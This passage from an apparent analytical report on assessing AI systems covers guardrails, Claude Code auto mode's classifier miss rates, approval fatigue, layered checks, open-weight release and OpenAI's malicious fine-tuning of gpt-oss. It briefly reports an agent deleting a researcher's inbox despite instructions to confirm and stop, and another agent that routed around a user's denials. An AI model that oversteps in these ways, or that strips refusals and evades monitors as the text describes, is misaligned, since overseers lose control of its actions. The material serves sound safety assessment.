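However, a tool's author could make a false declaration, and an accurate one can become outdated. OpenAI points out that a read-only connector may gain the ability to write in an update, and recommends keeping new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them. Warnings would also be very common, because a browser already supplies untrusted content and a way to send data out, so adding almost any private data would trigger one. Many users would learn to ignore them. A better default would be for the harness to keep private data and open web access in separate sessions unless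 the user deliberately combines them.

Tool authors still have to describe their tools accurately and announce changes, but they may know less about their own code than they used to. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Agents may eventually write most of their tools as they need them. Those tools would have no outside author to hold responsible and no published version to review, so the assessment would have to concentrate on the agent's ability to run code and the credentials its code can use.

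## How guardrails limit what a system can do

A developer that gives an agent a powerful tool can still limit what the agent does with it. Suppose a company's support agent works with a customer database, and the company wants to prevent the agent from deleting it. The company has four main options, and they fail in different ways.

### Four ways to prevent one deletion

The company can **withhold the affordance** by giving the agent a login that can read and edit records but can't delete the database. The database will then reject any command to delete it. Security engineers call this least privilege: giving each program only the access its job requires. Cutting off the network works the same way. This option fails if the agent can get another login, and it also blocks any deletion the company might want the agent to make.

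The company can instead **put a check between the model and the affordance**. The login allows deletion, but the harness holds each deletion command until a person or another program approves it. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs are also checks. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose output filter for sexually explicit pictures was only partly successful. A check lets wanted deletions through, but it can mistakenly block some of them or approve unwanted ones.

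A third option is to **watch and revoke**. The agent can delete without asking, but software monitors its actions, and staff can pause it, cancel its login or ban a customer who uses it to do damage. Because the first deletion may succeed, this option suits harms that the company can reverse, here by restoring a backup, and harms that take many steps.

Finally, the model's developer can **train it to refuse**, so that it declines to delete databases or asks first. The login still works.

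Withholding a login shrinks a₀, the affordances the system has today, and therefore C(a₀), what it can do with them. Checks and revocation do the same when they work. Refusal training changes only a propensity and does not change a₀.

If a jailbreak, a planted instruction or an unusual situation leads the model to write the deletion command despite its training, a restricted login blocks the command and returns an error message. Without that restriction, a company that relied on training loses its database. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks despite extensive safety training, and describes separate filters to defend them.

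Instructions in a prompt have the same weakness as training, because they only work if the model follows them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

An advantage of refusal training is that it applies wherever the model is used, including with tools that nobody thought of when setting the permissions. It is also one of the few options when the answer itself is harmful. A developer can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent by withholding a tool, so the developer has to rely on refusals, filters and account bans. Someone who has the weights can get around all three.

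### What an assessment should ask

An assessor should first find out which routes a guardrail covers, because it has no effect on actions that bypass it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before every action that required a permission. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without asking. A user who had tested only the chat mode would have thought the mailbox was protected.

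Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar gap. In its *auto mode*, a classifier model judges whether actions are dangerous and approves or blocks them in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can edit files in its project folder without this check because people can review those edits later. This is reasonable for ordinary code but riskier for a settings file that controls a live service. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had, particularly because of these unchecked edits. Its tasks were deliberately unclear about how far the user's permission extended.

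The miss rate in that test was 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The other figures below come from Anthropic, including those in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
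| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference between them probably comes from the kinds of action tested. Sending passwords to a stranger is dangerous whatever the user said, whereas deleting old files is dangerous only if the user didn't mean those files. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An assessor should therefore use the miss rate for the kind of mistake the agent is likely to make. With only 52 real cases, a measured rate of 17% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

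#### Deliberate attacks and blocked work

When the danger is a deliberate attacker, the assessor also needs to know how hard the testers tried. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get past the newest version. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers of an older version found 13 in 695,000 attempts.

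Testers found vulnerabilities at a lower rate in the newer filters, but chance could explain the difference. At the older filters' rate, they would have expected 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and found one or none about 12% of the time. Attackers had got past the older filters mainly by disguising requests or answers as something harmless, so the newer ones judge each answer together with the request that produced it.

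Guardrails can also block legitimate work by mistake. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which the filters ran without affecting users, the newest version would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. However, their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably didn't come from the new design. A rate of 0.05% is still 500 refusals per million requests, and these probably affect mostly people doing legitimate work in chemistry or biology.

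Anthropic reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 actions has about a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. These errors are tolerable because a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task.

#### Who can switch it off, and whether it still fits

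Many users turn guardrails off if they can. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In auto mode, a classifier decides which actions to approve, and it is designed never to approve a few dangerous ones, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company. But a user can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The company could stop a determined employee only by withholding access.

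An attacker or the agent might also try to change the settings. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that the settings file in a code repository can't switch a user into auto mode or the mode that skips checks. This is sensible because users often download repositories from strangers. Auto mode also has a rule against the agent changing its own permissions.

Users sometimes have too little control over an AI system. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action without telling the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, users couldn't revoke a session's access to a folder after granting it. These products may have changed since, but an assessor should test whether each setting works as labelled.

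A guardrail that works on a system today may not work after the system changes. Anthropic's newest weapons filter includes a *probe*, which detects harmful content from the model's internal activity. The probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's activity, so Anthropic can't assume it will work on a different model. Permission rules go out of date when a system gets new tools. Yan built software that assigns tools to categories such as "delete" and "spend", so that a user's rule for a category applies to every tool in it. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, the software agreed with human reviewers about the main type of action for 90%, but its full set of labels matched theirs for only 69%. If it labels a dangerous tool as harmless, the user's rule may never apply to that tool.

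### Human approval and fatigue

Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker check when requests are frequent, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length.

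The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But its data from real use suggest the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence, since most requests are harmless. Users may read plans more carefully than permission requests, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

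Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully
- 33.6% said they skim them
- 20.6% said they approve by default
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time

People seem to save their attention for the requests that worry them. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator access. But one interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything." The percentages may not hold for developers in general, because the respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media. Self-reports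 also probably make people look more careful than they are.

Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of approval requests. Yan tested this on 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories, such as spending money.

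The rule-writers blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the people who were asked to approve or reject each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then approved many of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

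In Yan's study, people who approved each action did at least as well as the automated reviewer, which appears to conflict with Anthropic's results. They probably blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, judging by the number that got past the rule-writers. Yan's participants probably did well because their task was easier. They saw only 18 actions, described in everyday terms, and more than a third were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones.

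Developers should therefore ask for approval rarely, and mainly for actions that nobody can undo. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend stricter limits on irreversible actions than on reversible ones. They also argue that it is crucial to establish how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue. If a company doubles its agents but not its reviewers, its guardrail weakens even though the software is the same.

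It can also be unclear what a refusal rules out. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A person may object to one command or to the whole approach, but a "deny" button rarely lets them say which.

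Researchers have proposed better permission systems, but none of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed fully achieved all three of the properties they looked for: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent permission requests and an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control.

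### When layers fail together

Developers often combine guardrails so that one catches what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of those actions. But if the second check misses half of the actions that the first one misses, both miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. Testing the second check separately wouldn't reveal this difference, because its overall miss rate is 10% in either case. The combined miss rate depends on how often the second check misses actions that the first has missed.

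Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers makes it possible to work this out for a person and a classifier:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the failures had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both the classifier and the people, but 110 did. The people blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Adding a person to the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110, while adding the classifier to a person would have reduced them from 910 to 110.

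Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. Auto mode also has two checks that use different information. One scans the web pages and files that the agent reads for planted instructions. The other judges the agent's actions without receiving that content or the agent's explanations, so neither can influence its decision. This design seems good, but a patient attacker can still look for an approach that defeats both checks.

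Adding layers doesn't always reduce misses. Auto mode's action classifier has two stages, and the second examines only the actions the first has flagged and can clear them. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, while the two together missed 17%. The second stage also reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. An assessor of a two-layer system should therefore ask whether either layer can block an action alone or whether both have to agree. Letting either layer block reduces misses but increases wrongful blocks.

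Monitoring an agent and revoking its access can make an imperfect check much more useful by limiting the number of tries. If two checks together miss 1% of attempts and attempts are independent, an agent that tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Stopping the agent after three blocked attempts lowers that chance to about 3%. Auto mode similarly stops the agent and escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

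### Usefulness and commercial pressure

The main objection to relying on guardrails is that they make products less useful, so companies will loosen them. The filters Anthropic described in 2025 added 23% to computing costs, and an earlier prototype refused far too many harmless requests. If a competitor's agent interrupts users less often, a company has a reason to make its own agent ask fewer questions.

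When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. It said business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although keen users may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but many users who get auto mode by default will never read that advice.

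Anthropic can reasonably reply that the human approval it replaced was barely working. It also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result is consistent with the experiment. Moving from human approval to a classifier probably made most users safer, though those who had read every request carefully may have lost some protection.

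Guardrails can also let people grant affordances they would otherwise refuse. A company that would never give an agent unrestricted access to its customer database might let it edit records if it can't delete them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions. Better engineering can also reduce the computing overhead of guardrails. Anthropic's newest weapons filters have 3.5% of the overhead of the older version.

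This reply is right, but it makes the guardrail part of the reason for granting the affordance. If the developer later relaxes the guardrail, the affordance usually stays. Extra use can also cancel the guardrail's benefit. If a check stops 90% of harmful actions and the developer responds by letting its agents do twenty times as much work, harm doubles. A developer should therefore record which affordances depend on which guardrails, and reassess both when it loosens a guardrail or expands the work that the guardrail is supposed to make safe.

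## Why releasing the weights is a separate decision

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it chooses the model's tools, users and guardrails. Once it publishes the weights, everyone who downloads a copy makes those choices for themselves.

### What a developer can publish

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups: the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (such as training data and test results), and components that help them replicate it (such as training code and settings).

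A model's weights are enough to run and fine-tune it, though not to reproduce it from scratch. Training code is of little use to someone who can't pay for a training run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts publishing the weights alone as an open release. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models.

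Solaiman arranges releases on a gradient of six levels, with examples from 2018 to 2022:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access at each stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app for simple queries | Midjourney |
| API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
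| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

A staged release is a schedule rather than a fixed level of access, and it can end at any level. GPT-2's ended with OpenAI publishing the weights. A developer can also limit hosted, API or download access to people it has approved.

### Where the developer loses control

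Publishing the weights, the fifth of six levels on this gradient, differs in kind from the other steps in how it affects affordances. A developer that moves from an app to an API gives customers more freedom but can still remove a tool, ban a user or switch the model off. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things. Also publishing the data and code changes much less, because the people holding the weights could already run the model however they liked.

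In the notation used earlier, the developer of a hosted model chooses a₀, the system's current affordances, and so largely determines C(a₀), what the system can do with them. After the weights are released, each holder chooses their own a₀. The developer then has to consider C(a) for every a that any holder could assemble, and for a rich and skilled holder, what the system can do comes close to the model's absolute capabilities. Fine-tuning can go beyond those capabilities because it produces a different model with a different C.

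Some researchers have looked for a halfway point between an API and a download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe three:

- *Split deployment* keeps some of the model's layers on the developer's server. It is slow, because the two parts have to exchange data at every step, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small.
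- *Hardware locking* ties a model to particular secure chips, which many users won't have.
- *Homomorphic encryption*, which allows computation on encrypted data, works in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters. The largest open models have about a trillion.

A developer could also let only approved people download the weights, but Solaiman warns that they may pass them on.

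A developer can learn more about a model before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The earlier stages could inform the decision to publish, but publication still couldn't be undone.

### The argument from irreversibility

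Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and Sharkey and colleagues supply the premises of the argument for treating this decision separately:

1. Nobody can recall every copy of published weights.
2. Guardrails outside the weights disappear, and holders can remove trained-in refusals.
3. Holders can add any tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning.
4. The developer can't monitor what they do.

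The developer must therefore assess the most dangerous configuration that a capable holder of the weights could build, even if the version it publishes is harmless. It must also get this right the first time, because it can't undo a mistake that a later assessment reveals.

Sharkey and colleagues would withhold weights until the developer has shown that releasing them is safe. Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". But they thought that open-sourcing had done much more good than harm up to 2023, and that the models of the time were arguably not yet capable enough to worry them.

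A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to cut off access to the model later. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. About two weeks later it restored Fable 5 worldwide, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports. Anthropic could not have obeyed the order if it had already published the weights.

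Because a developer can publish a hosted model later but can't withdraw a published one, waiting can be worthwhile even if the model is probably safe. Suppose that:

- p is the chance that the model has a serious danger the tests missed
- d is the chance that waiting m months would reveal it
- H is the extra harm that publishing would then cause
- b is the monthly benefit of open weights over hosted access

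Waiting is better if p × d × H > m × b. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit is $10 million a month, so a three-month delay costs $30 million. If p is 1%, d is 50% and H is $10 billion, waiting avoids an expected $50 million of harm, so it is worth it. If p is 0.1%, waiting avoids only $5 million and the developer should publish. Most small models are probably in the second case. Waiting also achieves almost nothing if d is close to zero, for example because nobody is testing the model in the meantime.

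### How well the premises hold up

#### Recall, theft and rivals

Even defenders of open weights accept that nobody can recall the weights once they are published. But they doubt that keeping weights private is much safer, because someone can steal a hosted model or a rival can match it. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

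The possibility of theft weakens the case for withholding weights less than competition from rivals does. A government that steals a model to gain an advantage has a good reason not to share it, so theft may add one dangerous holder, while publication would add thousands. Rivals, however, may publish models of their own. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei writes that *distillation*, which trains one model on another's outputs, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier. If one of them publishes an equivalent model in six months, an American company that withholds its own delays the public availability of such a model by six months at most.

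How much a short delay helps depends on the danger. Software companies can fix a lot of flaws in six months. Amodei thinks defending against engineered viruses would take years, so a short delay helps much less there unless other developers also hold back.

#### Safeguards inside the weights

A filter is a separate program, so someone running the model can leave it out. Removing refusals takes a little more work. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of tamper-resistant training often claim their models withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker doesn't need to collect harmful training examples, because the model can write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken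 refusals by accident.

Filtering the training data looks more promising. If a developer removes hazardous material before training, the model never learns it, so an attacker has less to recover. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, and that one method needed less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

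Filtering training data doesn't always work, and one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for simple tendencies such as toxicity, and researchers don't yet know whether it can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones. Anyone who has the weights can also supply the missing information. When researchers gave a filtered model a text that contained the answers, such as a scientific paper, it could still answer questions about biological threats. Even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome that resistance.

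So filtering probably helps most against people who don't know which papers or training data to look for. That is still valuable, since a hosted model's refusals also mostly protect against people who need the model's help.

#### The cost of running a large model

An ordinary computer can't run the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse at the frontier therefore comes mainly from actors who can afford the computing power and the engineers.

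But only one of them has to remove the safeguards. According to the same framework, a professional team could do this and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. If the work cost $50,000 and 10,000 people used the model, that would be $5 each. They would still have to pay to run it, but they could rent the hardware, and the rent for running the same weights would fall over the years. The developer makes the release decision once and therefore has to allow for cheaper chips and for scaffolding that nobody has written yet.

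#### Monitoring

Hosted services miss a lot of misuse. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia telling critics that attempts to weaken safeguards or use models for cyberattacks are "not unique to open systems". This is true, and OpenAI's monitoring was slow to catch the closed models that broke into Hugging Face.

Still, OpenAI could quarantine the model afterwards, and outside investigators could study what the agents had written. Nobody could do either with a copy on a criminal's machines. The developer of an open model has to rely on indirect signs, such as modified versions that people publish or abuse of similar hosted models. Some watermarks could help trace the output, but they depend on software that the user can turn off.

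This also makes it hard to accept that Tse and colleagues' framework leaves out loss of control. They excluded it because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes that danger worse. But when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models misbehaved in 2026, the companies responded by pausing access, adding monitors and cutting connections. The original developer can't do any of this to other people's copies, so each holder would have to be as careful as the company, and many won't be. Z.AI also publishes its own models' weights, so it has an interest in keeping the list of risks short.

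These replies show that withholding weights is an imperfect and often temporary protection, but they don't defeat the argument for doing so when a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. For models without dangerous capabilities, the argument gives little reason to withhold the weights, and Amodei himself calls such open models "a public good".

### What open weights are good for

In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, set out the benefits of open weights in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft's updated copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the large technology companies behind the letter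 have business interests in open models.

**Independent research.** The letter says open weights let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine how models behave and find their vulnerabilities. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, which let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. Seger and colleagues suggest giving selected researchers special access to closed models instead. This would help, but the company would usually choose the researchers and set the terms, as OpenAI did in its pilot with embedded assessors. Anyone with enough hardware can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

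**Privacy.** Open weights let organisations "control their own data", in the letter's words. A hospital can run a model offline on its own machines and never send patient records to an AI company, a level of privacy that no hosted service can fully match.

The best evidence on competition comes from a November 2026 report by two congressional committees, even though its purpose was to warn against Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, relays its finding that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August, 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs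 requests to different models, went to open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, but the figure also leaves out everyone who runs a model privately.

**Defence.** According to the letter, attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Amodei replies that wide access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. Seger and colleagues explain that experience with open-source software may mislead people here, because flaws in a model are harder to find and fix than bugs in ordinary software, and a person misusing the model has good reason to keep the old version. The letter's case seems fairly good for cybersecurity, where an open model can help people find and repair flaws in their own code. It is weak for biology, where a defender with the same model still has to develop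 and distribute a vaccine.

One argument for releasing weights is that it makes power less concentrated. The letter warns against leaving "critical technology in the hands of a few providers". The June shutdown supports this, since one government order cut off Anthropic's customers all over the world. A business with its own copy of an open model would have kept working. A release can't be undone, which makes a bad one so serious but also protects users if a company or government wants to take the model away.

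### Policy in the United States

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It didn't rule out later restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a year later, went further and called for a supportive environment for open models.

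By July 2026, Chinese open models had become strong enough to worry US officials. The Decoder relays a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban on open weights. He argues that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation.

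Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *open weights* page of posts, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while trying to ban everything that makes them good. Suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and has published no weights. But a test that applies equally to Anthropic's own models is a poor way to protect its business. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects more broadly that government restrictions are currently a greater danger to innovation and liberty than open models are to security. This is a strong argument against banning a whole category of models, but a weaker one against testing the few that could do the most harm.

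The government has so far chosen neither mandatory tests nor a general ban. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a voluntary review of advanced models that leaves out open ones. In the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, anonymous sources describe the exemption as one for Chinese developers' open-weight models. Chinese companies might not have volunteered anyway. If the exemption also covers American open models, the government will review only the releases that a company can reverse.

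The November congressional report recommends relying less on Chinese models, partly by supporting American open ones. Uren likes that recommendation but finds the report vague about security risks. A better supply of American models would reduce dependence on China but wouldn't make any particular release safer, because copies of an American model are just as hard to recall.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

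The EU's AI Act sets fewer requirements for most open models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to write the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

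This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they publish the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the accompanying Code of Practice recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release, and so encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warning downstream users of the risks. A licence can also prohibit harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce one. They cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

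The Commission's power to order a recall has a similar limit. A recall order could stop a developer from distributing a dangerous model, which would make the model harder to find, but it wouldn't delete the copies people already had.

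## How a release of weights is assessed

Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so an assessment of an open release has to cover what other people could modify the model to do. Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of what someone could do after training the model to stop refusing. The fullest published attempt to assess this risk is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025.

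### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they attacked their own company's model before its release. They imagined someone misusing the model who had machine learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This person couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further.

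The team called its approach *malicious fine-tuning*. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training covered specialist material and the use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far from a dangerous level for extra training to matter.

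They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, so a model weaker than o3 should be below that level too.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
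| Obscure practical knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 | Above most individuals, below their consensus |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below |
| Long questions about creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference | Above |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three | Below |

On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

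In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Most of its failures came from a general weakness at long tasks, such as giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

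OpenAI concluded in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even a well-equipped attacker couldn't bring the model up to High in biology or cybersecurity. It also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the state of the art for biology among open models, because on most tests another open model already scored as well or nearly as well.

The first conclusion is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it is still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolding simple, and that they didn't try restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The cyber result looks particularly likely to become outdated, since better scaffolding could fix some of the weaknesses that held the model back. The second conclusion is more secure because the team didn't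 fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

### What the reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It declined an urgent request to run all the tests with stronger scaffolding. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from the rest.

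METR's review (2025) was narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out anyone with more resources than the imagined misuser, such as a biology company that might retrain the model extensively and publish an improved version for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

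METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published its criteria for "High". This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests METR considered, all except ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in published protocols. The judgement that o3 was below High, and therefore that gpt-oss was too, seems to have depended heavily on that one test. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but wouldn't share them, so outsiders can see the scores but can't check whether they justify the decision. METR suggests showing the thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests, which seems a modest request given that OpenAI can't reverse the decision.

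### Marginal risk

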